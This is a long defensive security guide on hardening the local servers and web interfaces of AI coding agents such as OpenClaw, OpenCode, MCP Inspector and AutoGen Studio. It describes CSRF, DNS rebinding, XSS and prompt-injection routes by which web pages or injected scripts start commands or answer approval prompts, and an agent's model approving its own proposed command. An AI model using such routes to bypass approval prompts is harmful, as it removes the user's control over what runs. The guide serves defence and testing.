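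To test this, a reviewer can try to connect to each endpoint on the inventory with no token, with a wrong token of the right length, and with the real token. Only the real token should work. After a token change, the old token should fail too. In OpenClaw, a new token set through an environment variable takes effect only after a restart, so a user who replaces a leaked token without restarting leaves the old one working.

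### Sockets that identify the caller's account

A Unix socket lets programs on one machine communicate through a file instead of a network port. File permissions can limit who may connect, and the operating system can tell the server which account the caller runs under, so the caller cannot simply claim another. Windows has a similar mechanism called named pipes. A web page cannot open either kind of connection directly, so either would have kept out the page in Luz's demonstration, whatever the password was.

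OpenClaw sends approvals between its node service and its Mac app over a Unix socket. According to OpenClaw's *macOS IPC*, only the owner's account can open the socket file, and the app checks the caller's account again when a connection arrives. The caller must also prove it has a local token by computing a keyed code from it, so the token does not have to cross the connection. Requests expire quickly, which limits how long a recorded request can be reused.

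Sockets take more work to build. Developers need separate code for Windows, and a browser dashboard still needs a network port. If they keep that port open with the old exemptions, the socket adds no protection, because an attacker will use the port.

The operating system identifies the account that opened a connection, so any malware running under that account passes the check. Verifying the program's code signature can restrict which programs pass. OpenClaw's Mac documentation recommends matching the developer's signing identity for privileged functions, and a related socket for controlling the screen accepts only a particular signed client. That socket has a debugging option that admits unsigned programs, so a reviewer should confirm that the option is absent from the installed version. The account check can also fail if a program running under the user's account relays network traffic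 to the socket. Every remote caller then appears to be the user, just as connections through a proxy on the same machine appear to come from 127.0.0.1.

The basic check is to try to connect to the socket from a second account on the same computer. The connection should fail. The reviewer should then loosen the file permissions on a test machine and try again, to find out whether the server checks the caller's account or relies on the permissions alone.

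### Explicit pairing

A new OpenClaw device creates a cryptographic key pair, keeps the private key and signs its connection request with it. The owner can list the waiting requests with `openclaw devices list` and approve one by its identifier. A stolen copy of the shared token is therefore not enough to connect, because the owner hasn't approved the key on the thief's device.

That protection failed briefly in February 2026. According to OSV's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j* (2026), versions 2026.2.22 to 2026.2.24 let a client with the shared token or password present an unpaired device and claim operator scopes, including administrator, before anyone approved the device. The gateway accepted the shared secret as sufficient for any scopes the device requested. Version 2026.2.25, which also fixed the flaw that Luz found, required such devices to pair first.

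Pairing interrupts the user for each new device, and the user may approve the wrong one. To make mistakes less likely, the Mac app shows each device's name, platform, source address and requested access, and pressing Return alone does not approve anything. "Approve All" covers only the requests on display, so any that arrive later still need approval. Each device supplies its own name, however, so users should refuse an unexpected request even if the name looks familiar.

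Automatic pairing can be reasonable if it relies on better evidence than an address. When a node on a private network asks to pair, OpenClaw can log in to that machine over SSH, read the device's public key and compare it with the key in the request. It approves the node only if the keys match exactly, so another device behind the same network address does not qualify. By default, the gateway therefore requires stronger proof from a node on the private network than from a program on its own machine.

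A reviewer can test pairing by connecting a new client over loopback with the correct token. If explicit pairing is enforced, a pairing request should appear, and the client should be unable to do anything until someone approves it. If the same client then requests a wider scope, it should have to wait for approval again. OpenClaw records which devices it approved silently, and those are the entries to examine first when an unfamiliar device appears on the list.

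### Throttling without exemptions

Throttling slows guessing but does not identify the caller. Removing the loopback exemption applies the limit to the callers that the February flaw let through. OpenClaw never gives browsers this exemption, and setting `gateway.auth.rateLimit.exemptLoopback` to `false` removes it for other local programs.

The main drawback is that the owner can be locked out by accident. All ordinary local programs share an address, so a forgotten script that keeps presenting an old token could also block the command line and the Mac app. For browsers on loopback, OpenClaw counts failures by the page's origin instead, so a hostile site cannot lock out the user's own dashboard. However, this does not cap the total number of guesses from all sites together.

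By default, OpenClaw's gateway never locks out other local programs, but it delays its reply after wrong attempts, and the delay grows. OpenClaw acknowledges that the delay does not stop a caller that can open many connections at once, because the gateway compares the credential before it delays the reply. The gateway also keeps its counts of wrong attempts in memory, so replacing the gateway process clears them.

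To check the limit, the reviewer should send wrong tokens to a test installation until the limit is reached, then send the right one. If the exemption is off, the gateway should refuse even the right token until the lockout ends, and the log should show the failures. The reviewer should run the test from both a browser page and the command line, since the gateway can apply different rules to each. Anyone whose gateway still uses a password should switch to a random token before adjusting these limits. With a random token, throttling hardly changes the odds of a successful guess, but repeated `AUTH_RATE_LIMITED` entries in the log still show that something on the machine is sending the wrong secret.

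## Keeping outside web pages from reaching the agent

A random token protects an agent's local server from web pages only on the endpoints that require it. Browsers often let an outside page send requests to a loopback address, although they stop it from reading most of what the server returns. The page doesn't need to read the reply if its request starts a command or answers an approval prompt. Developers sometimes leave out the token check because they expect the browser to keep other sites from reaching the loopback address.

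### What the same-origin policy lets through

The same-origin policy generally stops a page from one origin from reading another origin's data. It still lets the page send many requests to other origins, because web pages need to link to other sites, show their images and submit forms to them. Browsers compare origins as written, so `http://localhost:18789` and `http://127.0.0.1:18789` count as different origins even though both can lead to the same gateway.

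Suppose a local server has an endpoint that starts a backup script whenever it receives a request, without checking who sent it. The user opens an outside page while the server is running.

1. The page's script asks the browser to send a request to the endpoint's loopback address.
2. The browser sees that the origins differ, but pages may send this kind of request, so it goes out.
3. The server starts the backup script and returns a result.
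4. The browser finds nothing in the reply that lets the outside page read it, and withholds it.

The script has run even though the page got no data back. This is cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which a page on one site makes the visitor's browser send a request that another service acts on. On an ordinary website, the forged request usually works because the browser attaches the visitor's login cookie. If a local server accepts every loopback caller, the request works without a cookie.

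### Simple and preflighted requests

Browsers send simple requests to another origin without first checking with the server, but they check before sending other requests. A simple request is roughly one that an ordinary web form or link could produce. It uses GET, HEAD or POST, has no unusual headers, and labels its body as form fields, a file upload or plain text.

Other requests need a preflight, in which the browser first checks whether the server accepts such a request from the page's origin. These include DELETE requests and requests with an `Authorization` header or a body labelled as JSON. If the server doesn't allow the request, the browser never sends it.

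The server answers in response headers defined by CORS (cross-origin resource sharing). The main one, `Access-Control-Allow-Origin`, names the origin that may read the reply. CORS loosens the same-origin policy, so if a server sends no CORS headers, the browser applies its full restrictions. Those restrictions don't stop simple requests, which the server may carry out before the browser checks the headers.

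Two common mistakes weaken the preflight. Some servers parse any body as JSON, even if it isn't labeled as JSON. They therefore act on simple requests, which need no preflight, though their developers may expect every call to need one. Refusing any body without the JSON label fixes this. Other servers allow every origin, often because a developer needed to get their own dashboard working on another port. Preflights from outside pages may then succeed too, and the pages can read the replies. Part of MLflow's server accepted requests from any origin before the 2026 repair. Copying the caller's origin into the response header is just as permissive.

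### WebSockets

A WebSocket begins as a GET request to switch to a lasting connection. The browser attaches the page's origin but sends no preflight, and CORS does not apply. Once the server accepts, the page can send and receive messages, so it could read an agent's pending approval requests as well as try to answer them. An unchecked WebSocket therefore usually exposes more than an unchecked POST endpoint.

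The server has to check the origin against its own list of allowed origins when a WebSocket connection opens, because the browser won't do it. The server also has to require a token. Scripts in a page cannot add an `Authorization` header to a WebSocket, so many clients send the token in their first message. The server should ignore all other messages until it receives a valid token, and close the connection if none arrives within a short time.

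### The address 0.0.0.0 and DNS rebinding

Some operating systems route requests to 0.0.0.0 back to the computer that sent them, although the address identifies no particular machine. A browser rule that covers only 127.0.0.1 and `localhost` would miss these requests. WICG, a community group that develops proposals for web standards, therefore classes 0.0.0.0 as a loopback address in its draft *Local Network Access*. The group expects a later change to the standard for browser requests to block all requests to that address. Until then, binding the server to 127.0.0.1 does not protect it from requests to 0.0.0.0 that the operating system delivers over loopback.

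DNS turns a name such as `example.org` into an address. The owner of a name chooses its address, and browsers identify an origin by the name. In DNS rebinding, a site changes the address behind its own name to that of a local service, so the browser treats the service as part of the site. Under the same-origin policy, the site's page can then read the service's replies, and its requests need no preflight.

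The browser still puts the outside site's name in the `Host` header, which contains the name used to reach the server. Scripts in a page cannot change this header. A gateway at `127.0.0.1:18789` can therefore refuse any request whose `Host` header doesn't match that address.

The server has to compare the `Origin` and `Host` headers of each request with a fixed list of its own names. Some servers try to recognise their own pages by checking only that the two headers match. This check fails after DNS rebinding, because both headers then contain the outside site's name.

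### MCP Inspector before version 0.14.1

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting language models to tools and data. Developers use MCP Inspector to test their MCP servers. The Inspector has a browser interface and a proxy, a local server that passes messages between the interface and the server under test. Many MCP servers are ordinary programs that communicate over standard input and output (stdio), so the proxy has to be able to start programs.

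According to OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), versions of MCP Inspector before 0.14.1 had no authentication between the interface and the proxy, so anyone who could reach the proxy could make it launch commands. The tool's makers had in effect assumed that only their own interface would contact it. Any web page that could send the proxy a request could run programs with the rights of the developer using the tool. An approval prompt in that developer's usual agent would not have helped, because the command never passed through the agent.

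OSV lists a severity of 9.4 out of 10, based on an attack over the network that requires no account and only passive involvement from the user, such as visiting a page.

The maintainers released version 0.14.1 in June 2025. The proxy now creates a random session token when it starts and requires the interface to send it. It also checks the `Host` and `Origin` headers. The token alone would stop a page that didn't know it, but the header checks still block outside pages if the token leaks, for example through a screenshot or a shared terminal log. In the repaired version, the environment variable `DANGEROUSLY_OMIT_AUTH` turns off the token requirement. A team that set it to get an old script working may still lack the main repair after upgrading, so it is worth searching launch scripts for the variable.

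### Deciding whether to accept a request

A local server should make the following checks before it reads the body of a request or does any work.

1. Bind to 127.0.0.1, or to its IPv6 equivalent `::1`, unless other computers need to connect. Binding tells the operating system which of the machine's addresses the server will accept connections on.
2. Compare the `Host` header with a short list of the names and ports that people really use for this server, and refuse the request if it isn't there.
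3. If the request has an `Origin` header, compare the whole value with a list of allowed origins and refuse anything else.
4. Require a valid token on every endpoint, whether or not there is an `Origin` header.
5. Never change anything in response to a plain GET request.

The comparison in step 3 should match the scheme, host and port exactly. Checking only whether the origin begins with or contains an allowed name can also match a longer name that belongs to someone else. Allowing every port on `localhost` is risky too, because it lets in pages from any other program running a web server on the machine, such as a half-finished project. The list should also leave out `null`, which browsers send for pages without an ordinary origin, including some local files.

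A missing `Origin` header doesn't reliably show whether a request came from a browser, because command-line clients normally don't send one and browsers leave it out of many GET requests. Refusing every request without the header would break the command line, while trusting them all would let some browser requests through. The agent therefore has to check the token to decide whether to accept these requests.

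Sending the token in a header is safer than sending it in a cookie. Browsers attach cookies automatically and don't separate them by port, so a page from another local server on the same host name may cause the browser to send the agent's cookie. A script must know the token to put it in a header, and the header also makes the browser send a preflight request if the page belongs to another origin.

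If GET requests can't approve commands or loosen settings, a forgotten token check on one endpoint does less damage. Browsers send GET requests for links, images and ordinary navigation, often without an `Origin` header, so an outside page can probably still reach that endpoint. The WebSocket handshake is also a GET request, so the server should change nothing until it has checked both the origin and the token.

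The table shows which of the first four steps stop each request.

| Request | Narrow binding | `Host` check | Exact `Origin` check | Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection from another computer | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Plain GET from an outside page | No | No | Only if the browser sends the header | Yes |
| Simple POST from an outside page | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Preflighted request from an outside page | No | No | Yes | Yes |
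| WebSocket from an outside page | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Request from an outside page to 0.0.0.0 | No | Yes | Only if the browser sends the header | Yes |
| Request after DNS rebinding | No | Yes | Only if the browser sends the header | Yes, unless the server hands it out |
| Request from another local program | No | No | No | Yes, if the program can't read it |

The entries for other computers and local programs are "no" because only browsers prevent the caller from changing these headers. Any other program can set them to any value. The token column has an exception for DNS rebinding because some servers include the token in their start page so that the dashboard can connect without asking for it. A page that uses DNS rebinding to read the start page as its own can also read the token, so these servers depend on their `Host` check.

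If the user reaches the gateway remotely through a private network, the `Host` list has to include the name used there. If a reverse proxy replaces the outside name with the gateway's own, the gateway's check always passes, so the proxy has to check the outside name instead.

### What MCP requires of local servers

An MCP client can start a server as its own child process and communicate with it over stdio. The server then needs no port, so a web page cannot connect to it. A server that uses HTTP does need a port and must protect it from web pages.

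The 25 November 2025 edition of the MCP specification requires HTTP servers to validate the `Origin` header on every incoming connection and to respond with status 403 (forbidden) if the header is present and invalid. It only recommends that local servers bind to 127.0.0.1 alone and that servers authenticate all connections. A local MCP server can therefore meet both requirements and still run its tools for any other program on the machine.

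The edition has no separate rule for the `Host` header. Clients send messages to an MCP server by POST, and browsers include the origin in POST requests, so an exact `Origin` check catches most DNS rebinding attempts. A `Host` check also covers GET requests that arrive without an origin, and it takes a few lines of code.

MCP servers may also give each client a session identifier, which is easy to confuse with the Inspector's session token. The protocol's security guidance prohibits servers from using sessions for authentication. The identifier shows which conversation a message belongs to, and a server that accepts it as proof of identity has skipped step 4.

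Many developers build their servers with the official software development kits (SDKs), so the SDKs' defaults matter as much as the specification. Until late 2025, the TypeScript and Python SDKs left protection against DNS rebinding off by default (CVE-2025-66414 and CVE-2025-66416, respectively). Version 1.24.0 of the TypeScript SDK and version 1.23.0 of the Python SDK turned it on, but only for servers created with certain built-in helpers and bound to localhost. Developers who assemble a server from lower-level parts still have to configure the protection themselves. An up-to-date SDK among a project's dependencies is therefore weak evidence that its server is protected. The reviewer also needs to look at how the code creates the server and whether the allowed list accepts every port on localhost.

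### Local Network Access in the browser

Browser makers have begun to restrict these requests. Under Local Network Access, a website needs the user's permission to connect to devices on the local network or to programs on the user's own machine. According to MDN's guide for web developers, *Local network access*, the main purpose is to protect routers and printers from CSRF. In a typical attack, an outside page changes a router's DNS settings so that the attacker can later send the user to false sites. Mozilla's *LocalNetworkAccess* adds that some devices assume requests from the local network are trusted. OpenClaw's developers made much the same assumption about loopback.

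The browser sorts addresses into public, local and loopback, and records which kind each page came from. When a page makes a request, the browser compares that kind with the kind of address it actually connects to. Under WICG's draft, a page needs permission to send a request to an address less public than its own. The page also has to be a secure context, which generally means that the browser loaded it over HTTPS. Otherwise the request fails, and according to Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, it fails silently.

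The draft requires this check on every new connection because of DNS rebinding, in which a site points its name at a loopback address after the page has loaded. If the site used plain HTTP, it gains no access, because the page is not a secure context. Over HTTPS, the draft exempts requests to the page's own origin, but the connection should still fail because a local server has no valid certificate for the outside site's name. In the master's thesis *Local Network Access Standard*, van Ieperen (2026) found that the permission prompts work against traditional DNS rebinding but protect less against some coordinated adversaries.

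A page served from a loopback address can make loopback requests without permission, so OpenClaw's own web interface, opened from the gateway, works as before. A dashboard on a public website needs each user's permission to connect to the agent's local server. Developers can avoid the permission prompt by serving the dashboard from the local server.

An earlier proposal, Private Network Access, used preflights to check which requests local devices accepted. Its rollout ran into difficulties, and the new design asks the user instead. The server has no part in the browser's decision, so it cannot use the browser's mechanism to refuse a site the user has allowed.

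### Which browsers restrict which requests

Chrome 142 introduced the permission in October 2025 for `fetch()` requests, images and other resources that a page loads, and pages loaded inside frames. Chromium 145 split it into one permission for the local network and another for loopback, so a user can let a site find a printer without letting it contact programs on the computer.

Chromium's developers delayed the permission requirement for WebSockets from version 144 to version 147 because of the holidays and concerns from businesses. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) for WebSockets received its third approval on 18 March 2026, and Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* list local network restrictions in the summary for version 147, which came out in April. When Luz and his colleagues reported the OpenClaw flaw in February 2026, Chrome had been asking for permission for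 about four months, but not for the WebSockets that the flaw depended on.

Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) describes a gradual rollout of Local Network Access (LNA) restrictions on desktop in Firefox versions 151 to 153, with Android to follow. CyberInsider, a security news site, reported that the restrictions are on by default for desktop users from version 153. Firefox extended them to WebSockets in version 154, according to smayya's *Enable LNA Restrictions for Websockets*, an entry in Mozilla's bug tracker. The entry also marks the change as affecting Firefox for Android, so the Android rollout may have progressed since the newsletter.

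Safari had no working permission prompt in the summer of 2026. In July, Gower (2026) proposed the underlying check for WebKit, Safari's engine, in *Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub*, and wrote that no native prompt existed yet. The proposal was still open in late August. The safe assumption is that an outside page opened in Safari can send requests to loopback as freely as before.

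WebTransport is a newer kind of two-way connection between a page and a server. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) for WebTransport planned restrictions for version 147, the same release planned for the WebSockets restrictions. One reviewer was still asking for a clearer specification of how the check would work, and the plan does not establish that the restrictions shipped. An agent that offers WebTransport therefore needs testing in the browser version its users have.

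WebRTC, the technology behind video calls in the browser, can open direct connections between machines. Chromium's *Intent to Prototype* (2025) warned that public websites can use it to probe the local network and attack vulnerable devices, but set no date for restrictions. MDN lists WebTransport and WebRTC among the connections that Local Network Access covers, but the list describes the technology in general, not what any one browser enforces. Until a browser maker announces a release that restricts WebRTC, it is safer to assume that WebRTC connections need no permission.

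Browser makers are still finding ways around the permission check that its first versions missed. Chrome 154 adds the check to Background Fetch, a feature for long downloads that continue after the user leaves a page. According to Chrome Platform Status' *Network / Connectivity*, sites could otherwise use the feature to bypass the permission.

### Why the server still has to authenticate

WICG states in its draft that the permission only mitigates attacks on local services. It gives the example of a router's administration page, which must defend itself against CSRF even if every browser adopts the restrictions. An agent's local server must also defend itself, because the current versions of the restrictions have several gaps.

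Chrome applies the check when a page loads a local address in a frame, but the draft records no such check when the whole browser window navigates to one. A link can therefore still send the agent a GET request, and a form can send a POST. The user would probably notice the window change, but by then the server has received the request. Step 5 makes the GET request harmless, and an exact `Origin` check blocks the POST.

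Pages from the local network are another weak point. According to the draft, Chromium enforces the permission only for pages from public addresses, although Chromium's announcement says it also covers requests from an intranet site to loopback. If the draft is right, a hotel's Wi-Fi login page could contact a guest's agent without permission. Chromium also treats a page as coming from the proxy that fetched it, so public websites count as local when a user browses through a proxy on a local address.

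The protection can also be absent or off, and the developer of a local agent can't control this. Android WebView, which apps use to show web pages, grants the permission unconditionally. Firefox users can disable the feature with a single advanced setting, and companies can approve sites in advance through Chrome's policies.

Even where the prompt appears, approving it can grant more access than the user intended. The draft lets each browser decide how broad a permission is, and a browser may let one site contact any local endpoint. One of the draft's examples is a workplace login page that contacts an authentication app on the user's machine. The employee has a good reason to allow this, but if the browser doesn't limit the permission to that app's port, the login page can also send requests to the agent.

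Users may also see the browser's prompt on sites with no obvious reason to connect to local addresses. Chromium's usage counter showed WebSocket connections to local or loopback addresses at roughly 0.1%, and Hubert Chao, who proposed the WebSocket restrictions, pointed to evidence that some websites open such connections to detect fraud. If a bank or a shop asks for access, a customer may allow it just to continue, and may then do the same on a hostile site.

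The browser's prompt also serves a different purpose from the agent's. Accepting it lets a site connect but doesn't approve any particular command. Programs outside the browser never trigger it. A server that requires a token can refuse any of these callers that lack it, regardless of which browser the user has or what he or she previously clicked.

### Testing the checks

A reviewer can test the server with a command-line tool such as `curl`, which can set the `Host` and `Origin` headers to any value. A browser is less suitable for the first tests because its own permission prompt may stop the request before it reaches the server. The reviewer should use a test installation and an endpoint that only reports status.

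Most of the tests should include a valid token. Without one, the server may refuse the request because of the missing token, and the reviewer learns nothing about the header checks.

| `Host` | `Origin` | Token | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | Listed | Valid | Accepted |
| Listed | None | Valid | Accepted, if the server supports command-line clients |
| Listed | Unlisted site | Valid | Refused |
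| Listed | Allowed host with the wrong port | Valid | Refused |
| Listed | `null` | Valid | Refused |
| Unlisted name | None | Valid | Refused |
| `0.0.0.0` with the right port | None | Valid | Refused |
| Listed | Listed | None | Refused |

The first row is a control. If the server also refuses that request, the headers may not be the cause of the later refusals. A reply to an unlisted origin should also contain no `Access-Control-Allow-Origin` header that matches that origin or allows all origins.

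The reviewer should then use a harmless command to repeat the tests on the endpoints that start processes, answer approvals or change settings. The server has to refuse the request before the command runs, so the reviewer should check the log or the command's output as well as the error message. Each WebSocket endpoint needs the same tests. Some servers accept the connection and check the origin when the client's first message arrives, which is fine if the client can't do anything else before that check.

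For a final test in a real browser, the reviewer can serve a page from another port on the same machine and have it send a request to the agent. Both addresses are on loopback, so Local Network Access does not apply and the result depends on the server's checks. The server should refuse the request unless that port is on the list of allowed origins.

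## Keeping injected scripts from answering the prompt

The checks on origin, host name and token all let the agent's own web interface through. That interface displays text from outside sources, including model output, file names and tool results. If it inserts this text into the page carelessly, the browser may run part of it as a script, which can answer approval prompts as if it were the user.

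### How displayed text becomes a script

Browsers build pages from HTML, which uses tags in angle brackets to mark headings, images and scripts. If an agent lists the files in a downloaded folder and the interface inserts their names as HTML, the browser treats any tag in a name as part of the page instead of showing its characters. Some tags can carry script, which the browser then runs. This is called cross-site scripting (XSS), and the hostile script acts with the rights of the trusted page it runs in.

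Model output is especially exposed to script injection because interfaces usually convert it to HTML for formatting. Models tend to write in Markdown, which uses symbols such as asterisks to mark formatting, and many Markdown converters pass along any HTML tags in the text. An attacker who can plant text in a web page or email may be able to use prompt injection to make the model repeat a tag. If the interface displays tool results directly, the model doesn't need to repeat the tag.

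An injected script's requests carry the interface's own origin and host name, so the server's header checks accept them. The browser's local-network permission doesn't apply, because the page already comes from a loopback address. If the page keeps its token where scripts can read it, the script can copy the token and send it elsewhere. Storing the token in an `HttpOnly` cookie prevents this copying, but the browser still attaches the cookie to the script's requests, so the script can use the token while the page is open.

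When a user clicks Allow, the page sends the server a message containing the answer. An injected script can send the same message. Browsers label real clicks differently from simulated ones, but the check for that label runs in the page, and a script can bypass it by sending the message directly instead of clicking the button. The server then logs an approval from the user's session, even though no person approved the command.

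Adding a second "Are you sure?" button to the page doesn't help, because an injected script can click that too. Asking for a password on the same page is little better, because the script can read what the user types.

### The OpenCode flaw of January 2026

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent with a web interface. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22813 Detail* (2026), the interface inserted any HTML from the model's responses into the page. It had no sanitiser to remove dangerous markup and no content security policy to restrict which scripts the browser could run. Anyone who controlled a response could therefore run a script with the interface's origin, `http://localhost:4096`.

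An outside website could control a response without influencing the model. According to the maintainers' advisory, reproduced from GitHub in GCVE's *GHSA-C83V-7274-4VGP* (2026), a link could make the interface load its chat sessions from another server. When the user opened such a link, the page still came from their own machine, but it displayed a session the attacker had written. The developers had in effect assumed that anything in the interface came from the user's own agent and was safe to insert as HTML.

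Running OpenCode in a terminal automatically started the server, so some users may not have known that the web interface existed. The server also had endpoints that could start any process, and the script could call them directly without an approval prompt. If those endpoints had required approval through the page, the script could have approved its own requests.

OpenCode's local server fetched the web interface's files from a remote site, so the maintainers could change the interface for everyone at once. On 9 January 2026, they made the interface ignore the part of the link that chose another server. Version 1.1.10 then disabled the web interface and the endpoints behind it. The advisory mentions no change to how the interface displayed responses, and warns that any later XSS flaw would still affect older versions.

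OpenCode's security policy describes the server as opt-in, so anyone who turns it on should check that the installed version sanitises model output. The policy also tells users to set a password. Without one, the server prints a warning but still accepts unauthenticated requests. A password keeps out programs that don't know it, but it doesn't stop an injected script, because once the user has logged in, the browser attaches the password to the page's own requests, including the script's.

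Fetching the interface from a remote site made the first repair fast, but it also lets whoever controls that site change the scripts in every user's interface. Including the files in the installed package removes this risk, although users then have to upgrade to get a repair.

OpenCode had fixed another serious flaw shortly before, in version 1.0.216. OSV's *CVE-2026-22812* describes a server that let any website or local program run shell commands. The XSS flaw remained until version 1.1.10, so a user could install the earlier fix and still be exposed to a script inside the interface. NVD lists a severity of 9.4 for the XSS flaw on version 4 of the CVSS scale, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-22813* (2026) gives 9.6 on version 3.1. Both scores assume that the user must take some action, such as opening a link.

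### AutoJack and the agent's own browser

An agent that can browse the web may add a second browser to the user's machine. This browser often has no visible window, and the model chooses which pages it opens. In June 2026 Microsoft described an attack it called AutoJack, in which a page in such a browser started a program through a local service, AutoGen Studio. AutoGen Studio is a prototyping interface for AutoGen, Microsoft's multi-agent framework. The script ran in the attacker's own page, so AutoJack wasn't XSS, but the local service still accepted the script's requests.

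For the demonstration, Microsoft's researchers built a small agent that summarised web pages and gave it the address of a hostile page. Once the agent loaded the page, the page's script opened a WebSocket to AutoGen Studio, which started the Windows calculator under the developer's account with no further action from anyone.

AutoGen Studio's authentication code skipped the MCP paths because its developers expected the code behind each path to check callers itself. The code behind the MCP WebSocket had no such check, so the WebSocket stayed open even when any of AutoGen Studio's three login methods was turned on and the ordinary endpoints required a login. The WebSocket also took the command to run from the caller's request and didn't limit which programs it could start.

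The maintainers' fix, dated 11 March 2026 in AutoGen's commit list, sends MCP requests through the normal login check. The caller now registers the command in a separate request, and the WebSocket accepts only the identifier of a registered command. If authentication is set to `none`, MCP requests still don't require a login. Microsoft also recommends an allowlist of programs that may start as MCP servers, but doesn't list one among the maintainers' changes.

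The Hacker News (2026) downloaded two pre-releases of AutoGen Studio, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, from PyPI, the main Python package index, and found the vulnerable MCP route in both. Microsoft's statement that the route never shipped in a PyPI release is true of the stable release it inspected, 0.4.2.2, which has no MCP route. A plain install skips pre-releases, so the flaw affected only people who had requested one of these two or had built AutoGen Studio from source before the repair. PyPI had no repaired version in June, and affected users had to install from source at commit `b047730` or later. Microsoft reported no attacks outside its own research.

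### Whether the page passed the origin check

Microsoft also says that the hostile page passed AutoGen Studio's origin check, which seems inconsistent with how browsers work. The check allowed `http://127.0.0.1` and `http://localhost`. According to Microsoft, this would stop a page in the user's browser but not the same page in the agent's browser, because anything the agent's browser loads inherits the identity of localhost. But both browsers run on the same machine, and a browser normally sets the `Origin` header from the page's address, regardless of where the browser runs. A page from `attacker.example` should have sent that site's origin, and a working check would have refused it.

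One possible explanation is that the list applied only to ordinary requests, through CORS, which doesn't cover WebSockets. Its entries give this some support, because they have no port, while AutoGen Studio's own page was on port 8081 by default. An exact comparison would have refused even that page. Microsoft also classifies the weakness as missing origin validation in WebSockets. The researchers may instead have served their hostile page from a loopback address, since they describe the demonstration as a controlled local one. A check that ignored the port would then have accepted the page.

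Microsoft's claim does hold for agents that run code outside a browser, because an ordinary program can put any value in the `Origin` header.

If the server never checked the origin, the same page could also have attacked AutoGen Studio from the user's own browser, at least where the browser didn't restrict WebSockets to loopback. Moving the agent's browser to another machine would not have prevented that attack. A developer can check which `Origin` header another product's agent browser sends by opening a page from an outside host name in that browser and logging the header that reaches a test server. The missing authentication was a fault whatever the header contained, because requiring a secret token would have stopped the page from connecting without it.

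### Giving the agent's browser a separate identity

Microsoft recommends separating the agent's browsing identity from the developer's by using a different operating-system account, a container or a virtual machine. A separate account can keep the browser from reading the user's token file, but both accounts share the machine's loopback addresses, so the browser can still reach the agent's local server. A container with its own network has its own loopback address, so `localhost` there leads back to the container, and the same is normally true of a virtual machine. Either may still reach the host through another address, so a firewall rule should block the ports that control the agent.

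Some container setups share the host's network for convenience, which makes the host's loopback services reachable from the container again. A reviewer can check for this by trying to open a harmless status page on the agent's local server from the agent's browser; the connection should fail.

The agent's browser also needs its own profile, without the user's saved logins. In particular, the profile should never hold a token for the interface where the user answers approval prompts, because the model could then open that interface and approve the command it had just proposed.

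### Displaying output safely

The simplest defence is to add outside text to the page as plain text rather than as HTML. Browsers have a separate function for each, and the plain text one shows tags as ordinary characters. File names, error messages, tool results and the command in an approval prompt rarely need formatting, so the interface can always display them as plain text.

A reviewer can test whether an interface treats file names as HTML by creating a file called `<u>test` on a Mac or Linux machine. If the name appears underlined, the interface has treated it as HTML. The test is worth repeating wherever file names appear, because developers often fix the main chat view and overlook a sidebar or a notification.

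Formatted model output needs a sanitiser, which removes all tags and attributes except those on a short permitted list. NVD mentions DOMPurify, a widely used sanitiser, among the protections OpenCode lacked. The interface should sanitise after it converts Markdown to HTML, because the conversion can create links and other active elements. Any later step that changes the HTML, such as adding colours to code, can make it unsafe again. To test the sanitiser, a reviewer can have the model return an HTML button that does nothing. The button should not appear, because a chat response doesn't need working controls.

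A content security policy (CSP) limits the damage if the sanitiser misses something. The server sends it as a header, and the browser then refuses scripts from sources the policy doesn't allow. A strict starting point for an agent's interface might be:

```
default-src 'none'; script-src 'self'; style-src 'self';
img-src 'self'; connect-src 'self'; base-uri 'none';
form-action 'none'; frame-ancestors 'none'
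```

Here `'self'` means the interface's own origin. The policy lets the page load script files from the local server but blocks scripts written directly into the HTML, a form injected scripts often take. It also lets the page make ordinary connections only to the local server and blocks images from other sites, since image addresses could carry data out. The last rule stops other sites from placing the interface in a frame, where a user might click Allow without recognising it.

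Two common exceptions weaken such a policy. Developers sometimes add `'unsafe-inline'` to the script rule to get an older component working, which allows scripts in the HTML again. The less obvious exception occurs when the local server also serves files from the agent's workspace on the same origin, because `script-src 'self'` then permits any script the agent has written or downloaded there.

Some output has to run scripts to be useful, such as an interactive chart or a preview of a web page the agent is building. The interface can show it in a frame with a different origin, so that scripts in the frame can't read the main page or its token. OpenClaw does something similar by giving previews of HTML documents their own isolated location, according to OpenClaw's *Operator scopes*. A different port is enough to create a different origin, but browsers share cookies across ports on the same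 host, so if the token is in a cookie, the frame also needs a different host name.

HTML's `sandbox` attribute can also isolate a frame. If it allows scripts but omits `allow-same-origin`, the frame's origin becomes `null`, which the local server should already refuse. If content from the interface's own origin is given both permissions, the isolation is largely lost, because a script in the frame can then reach the main page and remove the restriction.

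A desktop app can add another barrier by keeping powerful functions out of the part that displays pages. *Security model*, the documentation of a small open-source app that uses OpenCode, describes an interface with a strict CSP and no direct access to the operating system. The interface can only make a fixed set of calls to a separate process, which holds the credentials and applies the policy. This keeps an injected script from starting programs directly, but the script could still approve a command if answering a prompt were one of the permitted calls.

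### Separating the right to request from the right to approve

A chat page needs permission to send requests but not to approve the resulting commands. If the server lets only a separate client approve commands, a script injected into the chat page can still ask the agent to do something harmful, but only the other client can approve the command.

OpenClaw has separate scopes for writing and for answering approvals, so a user could keep scripts injected into the browser from answering prompts by giving it only read and write access and answering prompts in the Mac app. But the dashboard that OpenClaw opens from the gateway's own machine can have full administrator access, and then a script in it can both write and answer approvals.

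In team installations, OpenClaw can also limit the scopes each person can have. In its sample configuration, maintainers can answer approval prompts. Guests cannot approve commands and can only work in their own sessions, which must run in a sandbox. A maintainer can still both request and approve commands, so these roles don't separate a maintainer's chat page from that maintainer's approvals.

These divisions fail if the server checks scopes on only some of the routes to an approval. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28473* (2026) describes an OpenClaw flaw in which a client with only the write scope could answer prompts by sending the chat command `/approve`. The direct endpoint required the approvals scope, but the chat command called it through an internal client with higher privileges, so the endpoint checked that client's rights instead of the sender's.

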